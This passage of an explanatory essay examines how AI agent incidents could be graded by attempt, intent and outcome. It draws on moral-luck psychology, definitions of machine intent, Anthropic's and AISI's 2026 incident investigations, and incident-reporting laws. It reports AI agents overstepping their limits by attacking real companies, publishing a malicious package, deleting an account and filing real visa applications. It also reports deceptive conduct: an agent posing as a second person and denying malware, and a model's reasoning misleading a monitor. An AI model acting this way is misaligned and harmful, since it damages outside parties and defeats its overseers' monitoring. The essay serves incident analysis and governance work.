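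Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) records two more objections from students. One was that a reversed lottery, with the heavier sentence for those who miss, would be just as fair by the same reasoning. The other was that Lewis had shown at most that a lottery is acceptable, and had given no reason to prefer it to a fixed sentence of 22 years for both men, which would be simpler.

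The first objection has a partial reply. Some shooters are more likely to hit than others, and the usual lottery gives people who put their victims in more danger a higher chance of the harsher punishment, while the reversed lottery gives them a lower chance.

| Chance of hitting | Average sentence, usual lottery | Average sentence, reversed lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 14 years | 26 years |
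| 60 per cent | 22 years | 18 years |
| 90 per cent | 28 years | 12 years |

But a judge could achieve this without a lottery, by estimating the danger and setting the sentence to match. The lottery would then be useful only where judges couldn't make the estimate. The argument for the lottery also doesn't support the belief that Dee is more to blame than Dum, since it assumes they are equally guilty.

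There is no reason to assign severity grades by lottery. Nobody needs to treat two copies of an agent fairly, and giving identical commands different grades would only hide that they were identical.

### Is the intuition a bias?

Moore's case depends on taking people's reactions as evidence about blame, and those reactions are poor evidence if they come from a mistake. Several philosophers have suggested that because we rarely know how committed someone was to a plan, we treat success as a sign of serious intent. We may mistakenly keep doing so even when a thought experiment stipulates that both shooters were equally committed.

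In a 2008 study, the psychologist Fiery Cushman separately varied what a character wanted, what the character believed and what happened as a result. People's judgements about whether an action was wrong or permissible depended mainly on the character's state of mind. The outcome mattered more when people judged how much blame and punishment the character deserved.

That study used written stories, but in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had 180 people play for real money. In the main version, the first player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. One die had four faces that gave the first player everything, one that split the money equally and one that gave it all to the second player. Of the other two dice, one made the equal split most likely and the other made it most likely that the second player would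 get everything. The choice of die showed what the first player wanted, but any die could produce any of the three results.

The second player could then add up to $9 to the first player's money or take up to $9 away, without spending any of their own. Of the 30 people in this role, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and none responded only to the choice. The other five gave the same response every time. On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an equal split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one.

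In these figures, the effect of results is about three times that of intentions, but about half of it is presumably due to second players wanting to even out the money. In another version, the first player had to roll a die that gave each result an equal chance, and so had no control over the division. Second players still responded $2.17 less favourably to a selfish result. Subtracting this from the $4.29 leaves $2.12, which is a better measure of how much they held people accountable for bad luck and is still larger than the effect of intention.

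Many second players punished a fair choice that had an unlucky result, even though they could see it was the same choice as one with a fair result. They knew the odds of each die and had to decide in advance how they would respond to all nine combinations of die and result. This rules out the simple explanation that they mistook bad luck for an unfair choice.

*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) found that it matters what people are deciding. It used a similar game with 117 students, two dice and $4. Some recipients could add or subtract money, as before, while others could only choose whether to keep their partner for another round or switch to a new one.

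| What students could do | Took the choice of die into account | Took the result into account |
|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract money | 14 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Stay or switch partner | 24 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

Some students took both intentions and results into account, and others took neither into account. The comparison between the groups is complicated by 12 students who could change the payment but responded the same way every time, mostly by giving their partner the maximum. If students who never varied their response are excluded from both groups, the difference over results is statistically significant but the difference over intentions is not. If they are included, only the difference over intentions is significant. Both differences were significant when Martin and Cushman added the hypothetical answers of the students who rolled the dice.

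Martin and Cushman argue that a general bias would affect both decisions, so it can't easily explain why people ignore bad luck when they choose a partner. They argue instead that punishment evolved or developed partly to teach. Punishing somebody for an accident may make them more careful. When people choose a partner, they want to know how that person will behave next time, and intentions predict that better than outcomes do. A company deciding whether to keep using an AI agent faces a similar choice to the students who could stay or switch.

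The teaching explanation is plausible but does not fully fit the game. The partner who chose the fair die had already made the best available choice and had nothing to learn. Martin and Cushman acknowledge this and suggest that people are following a habit that is generally useful but doesn't help here. That comes close to calling the effect of luck a bias, though one limited to punishment.

Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery tested blame more directly in 2019. When participants compared two stories that differed only in the outcome, they tended to judge both characters equally blameworthy. When each participant read just one of the stories, those who read the one with the worse outcome assigned more blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nearly all of this difference came from participants judging the character who caused harm to be more negligent. These participants seem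 to have inferred from the harm a fault that the story did not describe.

Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń later connected this to hindsight bias. Once people know that something bad happened, they think it was more likely all along, so ignoring the risk looks more careless. Juries and incident reviewers usually see only what actually happened, like the participants who read one story.

Kneer and Machery's findings seem to conflict with the dice game, in which people compared every outcome and still punished bad luck. The most likely reason is that people judge blame and punishment differently. Kneer and Machery also found that the outcome affected punishment more than it affected blame. Many people appear to believe that the lucky and unlucky person are equally to blame, but still want to punish the unlucky one more.

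This weakens Moore's argument, since the greater resentment he relies on may partly reflect hindsight. It doesn't refute him, because a reader can imagine that a careless driver was more careless than the story says, whereas the two shooters' intention to kill is explicit and the same. A survey also can't settle what people deserve. If almost everyone judged the shooters equally in a careful comparison, Moore would lose his main evidence, but he could still say that almost everyone was wrong.

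### When the one who gets lucky is a machine

People may not apply the same habits to AI systems. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 Americans one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions a dry season left many local people seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

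Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. When the robot caused harm, participants blamed it less than the human or the company. When the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less if people fell ill than if rain prevented the illness. Stuart and Kneer call this an inverse outcome effect because it reverses the usual pattern of greater blame for worse results.

The evidence for the reversal is weak. Each of the 12 versions had only about 43 readers. The difference for the robot that knew was barely significant (p = 0.047, where the usual cut-off is 0.05), and the difference for the robot that didn't know was not significant (p = 0.078). The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that the outcome affects blame differently for robots than for people and companies (p < 0.001).

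Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible. When nothing bad happens, they don't need to find one, so they blame the robot freely. If this is right, people who train AI systems by reacting to their behaviour could teach them the wrong lesson by criticising the most damaging actions least.

Later studies of AI and blame fit parts of this explanation, although they did not repeat the experiment. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. When participants considered an AI system's decision more harmful or less fair, they blamed its designers and users more, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. Blame for the system depended most on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

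Delegation may follow a similar pattern. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), when a delegated task went well, people judged the person who had delegated it the same way whether it had gone to a human or a machine.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom people blame when they cannot blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, including one about lost data. At first, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system. They then learned that the system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and had to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the relevant judgements, depending on the method of calculation. Every case ended in harm, so the experiment did not test whether a luckier outcome would have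 changed how much these jurors blamed the AI.

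## What can stand in for criminal intent when an AI agent acts?

Attempt-based grading depends on what an agent was trying to do, because the law of attempt usually requires purpose. Courts infer purpose from a person's words and actions. Several researchers have tried to define intent so that investigators can do the same for software without first settling whether software has a mind.

### Intent without a mind

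Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, took his definitions from criminal law, partly so that developers would work with roughly the same idea of intent as a court. On his account, an agent directly intends a result if:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe or infer the result;
- by its own estimate, the action could cause the result;
- it aims at the result, or it had other options that it thought less likely to cause it.

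None of these conditions depends on success. Ashton's example is a person who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to claim the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die if it explodes. The bomber isn't aiming to kill them but "obliquely" intends their deaths, which in legal terms means knowing that a side effect is virtually certain if the plan works. The intent is the same if the bomb is a dud, or if the police supplied a fake that could never have exploded, as long as the bomber thought it might.

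The last condition for direct intent is too broad. Suppose an agent moves a database to a cheaper server, knowing that one such move in a thousand loses data. Leaving the database alone would have been safer, so the agent would count as intending the loss. The condition would therefore treat ordinary risk-taking as purpose. Ashton defends it by citing what courts infer when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head, but serious harm is close to certain there.

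*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower test, under which an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

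In the formal version, π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative, and U is the agent's utility (how good things are by its own standards). The agent intends outcome O if, for some alternative,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with O held at its value under π]

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative if O happens without the agent having to bring it about. If the alternative is then at least as good as π, O was the reason for choosing π. An agent may have several reasons, so the test can hold several outcomes fixed together. It uses the smallest set that makes the alternative at least as good, so that side effects don't count as reasons.

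An investigator who doesn't know the agent's utility can guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the question instead. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the same definition to measure whether models' intentions are consistent.

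The method can also give a strange answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the method implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it read the name C-4, or that the name may have made it prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. The change in behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right.

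The two definitions can also give different results in case B, in which a monitor blocks an agent's command to delete the customer database. The agent wanted to free storage space. It would still delete the records if they were about to become unreadable but would keep taking up space, so the loss of the records is a side effect under Ward and colleagues' test. Ashton would count the loss as obliquely intended, because the agent knew it was virtually certain. His answer is more useful for grading, since customers would lose their records whether or not that was the agent's aim. It also fits the Model Penal Code's rule for complete attempts, under which believing that the result will follow is enough.

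Many agents' plans are conditional. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose still counts as purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law aims to prevent. An agent that plans to delete a database if no monitor is running therefore has the purpose of deleting it, but an agent that will delete it only after confirming that a full backup exists arguably does not have the purpose of destroying the data.

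Some definitions of responsibility fit attempts less well. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) requires that the agent's action caused the outcome and that the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. This works for a completed deletion, but if a monitor blocks the agent's command, the agent has caused no data loss to be responsible for.

### Do models have intentions at all?

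*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that generative models have no mental states, dispositions or attitudes that amount to intentions, and that developing current models further is unlikely to change this. If so, an AI agent can attempt something only in a figurative sense.

One approach is to adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) does this while accepting that it is contentious whether AI systems really have mental states. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites another approach from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law can ascribe intentions to agents that have none and apply objective standards to what they do.

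Others look for intent in the people behind the system. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats an AI system's goal-directedness as evidence of its developers' and deployers' state of mind. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) doubts that courts would ever accept that an AI system has intent. It also criticises the EU's AI Act as circular, because a developer can be said to intend any foreseeable outcome. Grading schemes should also avoid inferring intent from foreseeability, since failing to prevent a foreseeable deletion is different from trying to delete something.

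The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project treats AI agents as actors between persons and things. On this view, they may commit crimes intentionally but, like children, are not culpable, and only the humans responsible for them could be punished.

The objection about mental states is strong against proposals to punish a model but weaker against severity grading. A reviewer who says an agent was aiming at the live database is partly predicting that it would have tried another command if the first had failed, and would have stopped if the database was already gone. Those predictions can be right or wrong whether or not the agent has a mind. But they are much harder to make when a model's statements and actions conflict, as they did in several of the incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026.

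### Four attacks on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models with access. No prompt specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

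- **Claude Mythos 5** read that someone at its fictional target would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To register, it hunted for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.
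- **An internal research model** lost access to its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It decided that the internet it could reach was a complete replica, attacked neighbouring systems and broke into one. This is the model that later recognised a real company and stopped.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not find the flag on its practice target, but found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.
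- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration stopped the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the session. It also broke into an outside machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

Anthropic found the fourth incident after its first report, then searched more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, and found no others as severe. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September, it had identified biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. In biased reasoning, a model reads evidence in ways that justify carrying on. Anthropic used "recklessness" to mean a tendency to persist with a task even when this could cause harm. Criminal law defines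 the word more narrowly and requires that the person noticed the risk.

### How Anthropic investigated the models' beliefs

Anthropic used four main methods, each with a different weakness.

| Method | What Anthropic did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Read what the model wrote between actions | Models do not write down everything that affects their choices |
| Follow-up questions | Cut a recorded session short and asked the model about its situation | The wording of a question changes the answer |
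| Resampling | Edited a recorded session, re-ran the model from that point and compared its actions | The edits and simulated responses may be unrealistic, and earlier misconduct in the record may influence the model |
| Interpretability | Used tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, or measure how closely it matches the activity that usually precedes a given word | The descriptions can be invented, and scores for single words are hard to interpret |

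Unlike the first two methods, resampling does not depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. As in Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the investigator changes one feature of the situation and sees whether the action changes. For instance, if a model attacks a server that it calls simulated, an investigator can add signs that the server is real. If the model then stops attacking, its belief that the server was simulated probably influenced its decision to attack.

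Anthropic still trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results and could not check every classification by hand, so it was more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Anthropic showed each output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs likely to be real. During the original session, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions.

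This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the copies had to answer the question, while the model in the session could ignore it and did so for 27 per cent of its actions. But for another 72 per cent, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, so ignoring the question explains only part of the difference.

In one of the three cases, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against automated registration "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, but became fairly confident that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's first report, it treated the 2026 date on the systems, which was correct, as proof that the environment was staged.

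Anthropic then resampled the session from just before the model committed to its plan, adding details such as genuine certificate information. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45 per cent. The model changed course only when the output included a line explicitly describing the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, no re-run uploaded the package by the original route, although 22 per cent looked for a simulated way to upload it.

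These results count against an innocent mistake, because a model that cared whether its target was real should have become more cautious once it saw that the target might be real. They also count against complete indifference, since the explicit statement did stop it. The model may have believed throughout that a simulation was much more likely, and mentioned the alternative without giving it much weight. It may also have treated the explicit statement almost as an instruction. As with GPT-4 and the C-4 instructions, we can't tell from the change in behaviour which explanation is right.

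The model's own activity seems to have made warnings less effective. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems in the task, the model stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs if the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Its answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time in ordinary questioning and 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the estimate to 2 per cent or less when Anthropic asked why it was proceeding. When it had acknowledged some chance of harm and was then asked that question, it retreated to certainty 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent.

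The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of them, one interpretability tool produced descriptions of the model's internal activity suggesting that the environment was real. This hints at doubts the model left unstated, but Anthropic considers the result inconclusive and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

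The written reasoning could also mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic tested a monitor on the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the talk of simulation led it to treat the actions as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A reviewer who uses an agent's reasoning as evidence of intent should therefore also examine the actions without the reasoning.

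### Opus 4.7 assumed permission, and Opus 4.6 tried to leave

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real website. In answer to follow-up questions, it identified the company as real 89 per cent of the time, but also claimed authorisation 75 per cent of the time. It seems to have assumed that the exercise's organisers had an arrangement with the company, because the site was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not.

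Resampling supports the idea that permission affected this model's behaviour more than realism did. In unmodified re-runs, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record for a business that was years old barely changed this. A banner forbidding unauthorised access cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of that engagement was read-only. A direct note from the operator that access was prohibited cut it to zero.

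The early Opus 4.6 model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, although it did not claim that the internet was simulated. About 1 per cent of the passages, all close together in the session, raised the possibility that the systems belonged to somebody else, but none questioned whether the model had permission.

The internal research model was somewhere between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. It did test whether the internet was real, but misread the results. Anthropic also re-ran its session with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty. In every re-run, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. Some of the harm in these incidents may therefore have come from giving a model an impossible task and no way to end it.

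### Anthropic's concern did not track the damage

In July, Anthropic said that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact, because the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5. The 15 systems that installed the malicious package probably all belonged to security companies that deliberately test suspicious software, although one of those companies lost credentials and had its database accessed.

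Anthropic was least concerned about Opus 4.6, which had taken control of somebody's machine and read personal information. Its main reason was that the model had repeatedly tried to abort. This is close to attempt-based grading, since the model's reasoning and whether it was trying to stop mattered most. But Anthropic also pointed out that its training had changed since that early model, and it had not investigated the fourth incident in the same depth. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to examine all four.

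### Mistake, wilful blindness or recklessness?

An honest mistake of fact, such as taking a live database for a test copy in case F, rules out purpose and knowledge but not recklessness or negligence.

Ignorance is less of an excuse for people who avoid finding out. A courier who suspects a sealed parcel contains drugs and deliberately doesn't look inside is wilfully blind, which courts sometimes treat as equivalent to knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is not true.

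Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real but never systematically tested whether it was. Under the Code, however, it would still lack knowledge if it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, and the evidence on whether it did is mixed. There is also no good evidence that it avoided testing in order to stay ignorant.

Recklessness is easier to support. The model considered that PyPI might be real, recognised that uploading malware there would then be wrong, and did it anyway. The Code weighs the risk against the purpose of the conduct, so even a 5 per cent chance of putting malware on a public registry could be a substantial and unjustified risk when the purpose was to win an exercise.

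The Code's rule on drunkenness is also a useful comparison. According to Open Casebook's *Appendix*, a person who misses a risk because they chose to get drunk still counts as reckless if they would have noticed it sober. Similarly, fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence that the original explained away after hundreds of its own actions. The comparison is imperfect because the mistake began with a false statement in Anthropic's prompt, not with a choice the model made.

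Opus 4.7 was mistaken about permission, which is a mistake of fact because the attack would have been authorised if the company had agreed to take part. The model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of re-runs, so its conduct looks more like negligence in the Code's sense, although Anthropic calls it reckless. Opus 4.6 briefly considered that its targets might belong to somebody else, which is some evidence of recklessness. Its attempts to abort don't count as abandonment because it went on to attack anyway.

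A reviewer could use the same methods to classify case F:

1. Read the agent's reasoning for signs that it noticed the database might be live. If it did, and carried on without checking, it was probably reckless.
2. Show the server name, recent orders and other evidence to fresh copies of the agent. If most of them recognise a live database, the original had the information it needed and was at least negligent.
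3. Re-run the agent from just before the deletion with a clear statement that the database is live. If it stops, the mistake explains the deletion. If it continues, the mistake probably made no difference, and the event is closer to the knowing deletion in case A.

### Careless actions that happen to fail

Suppose the agent in case F was reckless and an expired password stopped the command. As with the hiker who threw a burning match into dry brush, this would probably not be an attempt. England's Criminal Attempts Act, for example, requires a person to act "with intent to commit an offence".

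This limit makes sense because someone who risks a bad result is not trying to bring it about. If recklessness were enough, a driver who overtook on a blind bend and met nobody could be guilty of attempting to kill. The tests for where an attempt begins would also break down, because they measure how far a person has gone towards a goal, and a reckless person has no harmful goal.

State statutes on reckless endangerment, the offence in section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, differ over how real the danger must be. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* covers reckless conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious injury. The Maine Legislature's *Reckless conduct* requires the person to have created a substantial risk of serious injury.

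Reckless endangerment is a better model than attempt for much of what agents do wrong, including careless deletions and attacks on systems that the agent never checked it was allowed to access. Reckless endangerment offences protect people from physical injury, so an incident scheme would have to extend the model to cover lost data and stolen credentials.

The scheme's designers would also have to decide whether to require real danger. If the agent's password had expired, the data may never have been at risk, so a rule like Maine's could exclude the event. The words "may place" in Pennsylvania's statute make it easier to include, although a court could read them narrowly. The broader approach seems better for agents, because the next copy of the agent may have a working password.

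Small risks also add up when many copies of an agent take them, a point Ashton makes about automation in general. If an agent takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of wiping live data on each of 1,000 tasks, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 63 per cent. A reviewer who recorded only the losses would probably see at most two and miss hundreds of equally careless commands.

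## How do current AI incident rules and severity scales treat failed actions?

Laws on reporting AI incidents can miss failed attempts, because nearly all of their triggers require that somebody has already been harmed. Organisations that test agents often look instead at what the agent tried to do. In July 2026, one of these organisations had to judge a serious failed attack by agents in its own tests.

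### The malicious code that a maintainer refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two simulated networks that agents had to hack into. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions beyond the exercise, some aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

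In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent seems to have wrongly believed the project was connected to its task. The agent submitted the code for approval and created a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for it. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and planned the timing of the second account's support to make it look independent. A human maintainer rejected the code.

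AISI found no real-world harm, yet the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it as calling the matter "a serious security incident". AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause harm. It concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The finding of no harm needs qualification, because a suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment and Willison notes that the agent briefly had access to that environment. Anyone who grades by outcome would have to decide whether that access was a small harm or none.

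Under the law of attempt, the agent was far along. It had submitted the code and was waiting for approval, much like the English baker who handed in his bread tickets and waited for the parish to pay. Its state of mind is less clear. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI planned an independent review by METR, which also agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents, and was still settling the review's scope when it published the report.

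The count of 19 is also a poor guide to severity, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Grading each action separately shows only a series of failed steps, such as a rejected code change and emails that persuaded nobody, when together they look like one determined attempt that continued after people had begun to resist it.

### When does a company have to report?

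California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, in September 2025. It requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a 2026 paper on incident definitions, the usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of incident:

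- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

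For the last kind, the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law uses "catastrophic" only for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that deception is the only one of the four triggers that does not depend on confirmed harm. The wording of this trigger resembles the definition of an attempt. A model that lies to its developer "to subvert" its monitoring seems to fit whether or not the monitoring fails. The condition about increased risk brings back some of the objectivist view, because a developer could argue that a clumsy lie any reviewer would have caught showed no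 increase in danger. A subjectivist would answer that the danger is the model's willingness to lie to its developer.

California's lawmakers originally drew the other categories more broadly. In August 2025, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) described the bill as treating unauthorised access as a critical incident, with no mention of injury. Late amendments added "death or bodily injury" to both weight theft and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The final law was stricter on catastrophic risk, for which an earlier California State Assembly analysis had put the threshold at more than 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage.

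Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer finds out the next day. The earlier wording would have required the developer to report the theft, but the enacted wording does not require a report until somebody is hurt. The developer may never learn of the injury, because the thieves will be running the model on their own computers. Gomez and colleagues make this objection to harm-based triggers in general.

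An injury requirement is fairly easy to check, and it stops companies from flooding a state office with minor reports. Without it, "loss of control" might cover any agent that ignored an instruction. These are reasonable arguments for the amendment on loss of control, but weak ones for requiring injury in cases of weight theft, which is a definite event whether or not anyone gets hurt.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives its reporting deadline as 72 hours and its maximum penalty for repeat violations as $3 million, three times the maximum under California's law. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the final amended version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York therefore requires faster reports of the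 same events and, like California, does not require one for a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone.

The European Union's AI Act also looks mainly at results. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
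- serious harm to property or the environment

Gomez and colleagues read all four as requiring harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. That exception could cover some failed actions. For example, if an agent opens a patient's medical file without permission and a monitor stops it from publishing the contents, opening the file may already have harmed the patient's privacy.

The Act has firmer deadlines and penalties than most incident rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three provisions that set both a reporting period and a consequence for missing it, and two of them are European. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, requires some providers to report directly to the EU's AI Office and keeps the existing deadlines. A 2025 code of practice gives its signatories procedures for meeting the reporting duty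 for general-purpose models.

These laws would not have required a report of the attack on the open-source project, even if an AI developer had been running the test. Nobody was injured, and the agent deceived strangers, while California's law covers deception only when the developer is deceived. The laws resemble English criminal law before it recognised attempts. California's law also would not ordinarily cover case A, in which an agent deletes a company's customer database, because a lost database is not a bodily injury. It treats the completed and the blocked deletion the same, since it covers neither.

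### Washington's definition of a near miss

The US government took a broader approach in October 2026, though only in voluntary guidance for what it calls "super intelligence" agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as a significant, uninstructed action by such an agent that compromises the policies or safeguards meant to confine it to its task or keep humans in charge. This applies whether or not the action affects anyone outside. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

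"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. The reason, Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, is that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. The word partly serves as a mental element, because it separates what the agent set out to do from what somebody made it do. But it requires no finding about the agent's purpose, so it also covers an agent that strays from its task by mistake.

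Under this definition, an incident can also be complete before the agent achieves its goal. The attack on the open-source project failed, but the agent had already left the exercise and begun deceiving outsiders. If the exercise implicitly ruled that out, the event was a full control incident. Similarly, a person can commit burglary by entering a house to steal, even if there turns out to be nothing worth taking.

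Case B, in which a monitor blocks the agent's command to delete the database, is harder to classify because the agent broke its instructions but the safeguard worked. It is an incident if breaking an instruction is enough to "compromise" a policy, and a near miss if a compromise requires some control to fail. In case C, the agent's credentials never allowed deletion, so its command may not even have created a foreseeable risk. A reviewer should check whether other copies of the agent have wider credentials before leaving the case out.

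Leaving aside which organisations have to report, the three sets of rules would probably treat some typical events as follows:

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the customer database (case A) | No | Possibly, as serious harm to property | Incident |
| A monitor blocks the deletion (case B) | No | No | Incident or near miss |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if harm follows | Incident |
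| A maintainer refuses an agent's malicious code | No | No | Probably an incident |

Anthropic disclosed a smaller example in October 2026. Hoefer recounts that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The department processed none of them. The event fits the federal definition well but falls far below the thresholds in California's law.

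Reports of failed actions depend more on a company's candour than reports of completed ones do. Someone who loses a database will complain, but a blocked deletion may appear only in the operator's logs. Hoefer points out that a frank report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. Aviation's accident investigation rules are meant to encourage frankness by excluding blame. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, wants AI incident reporting to include near misses and to make them easier to report early.

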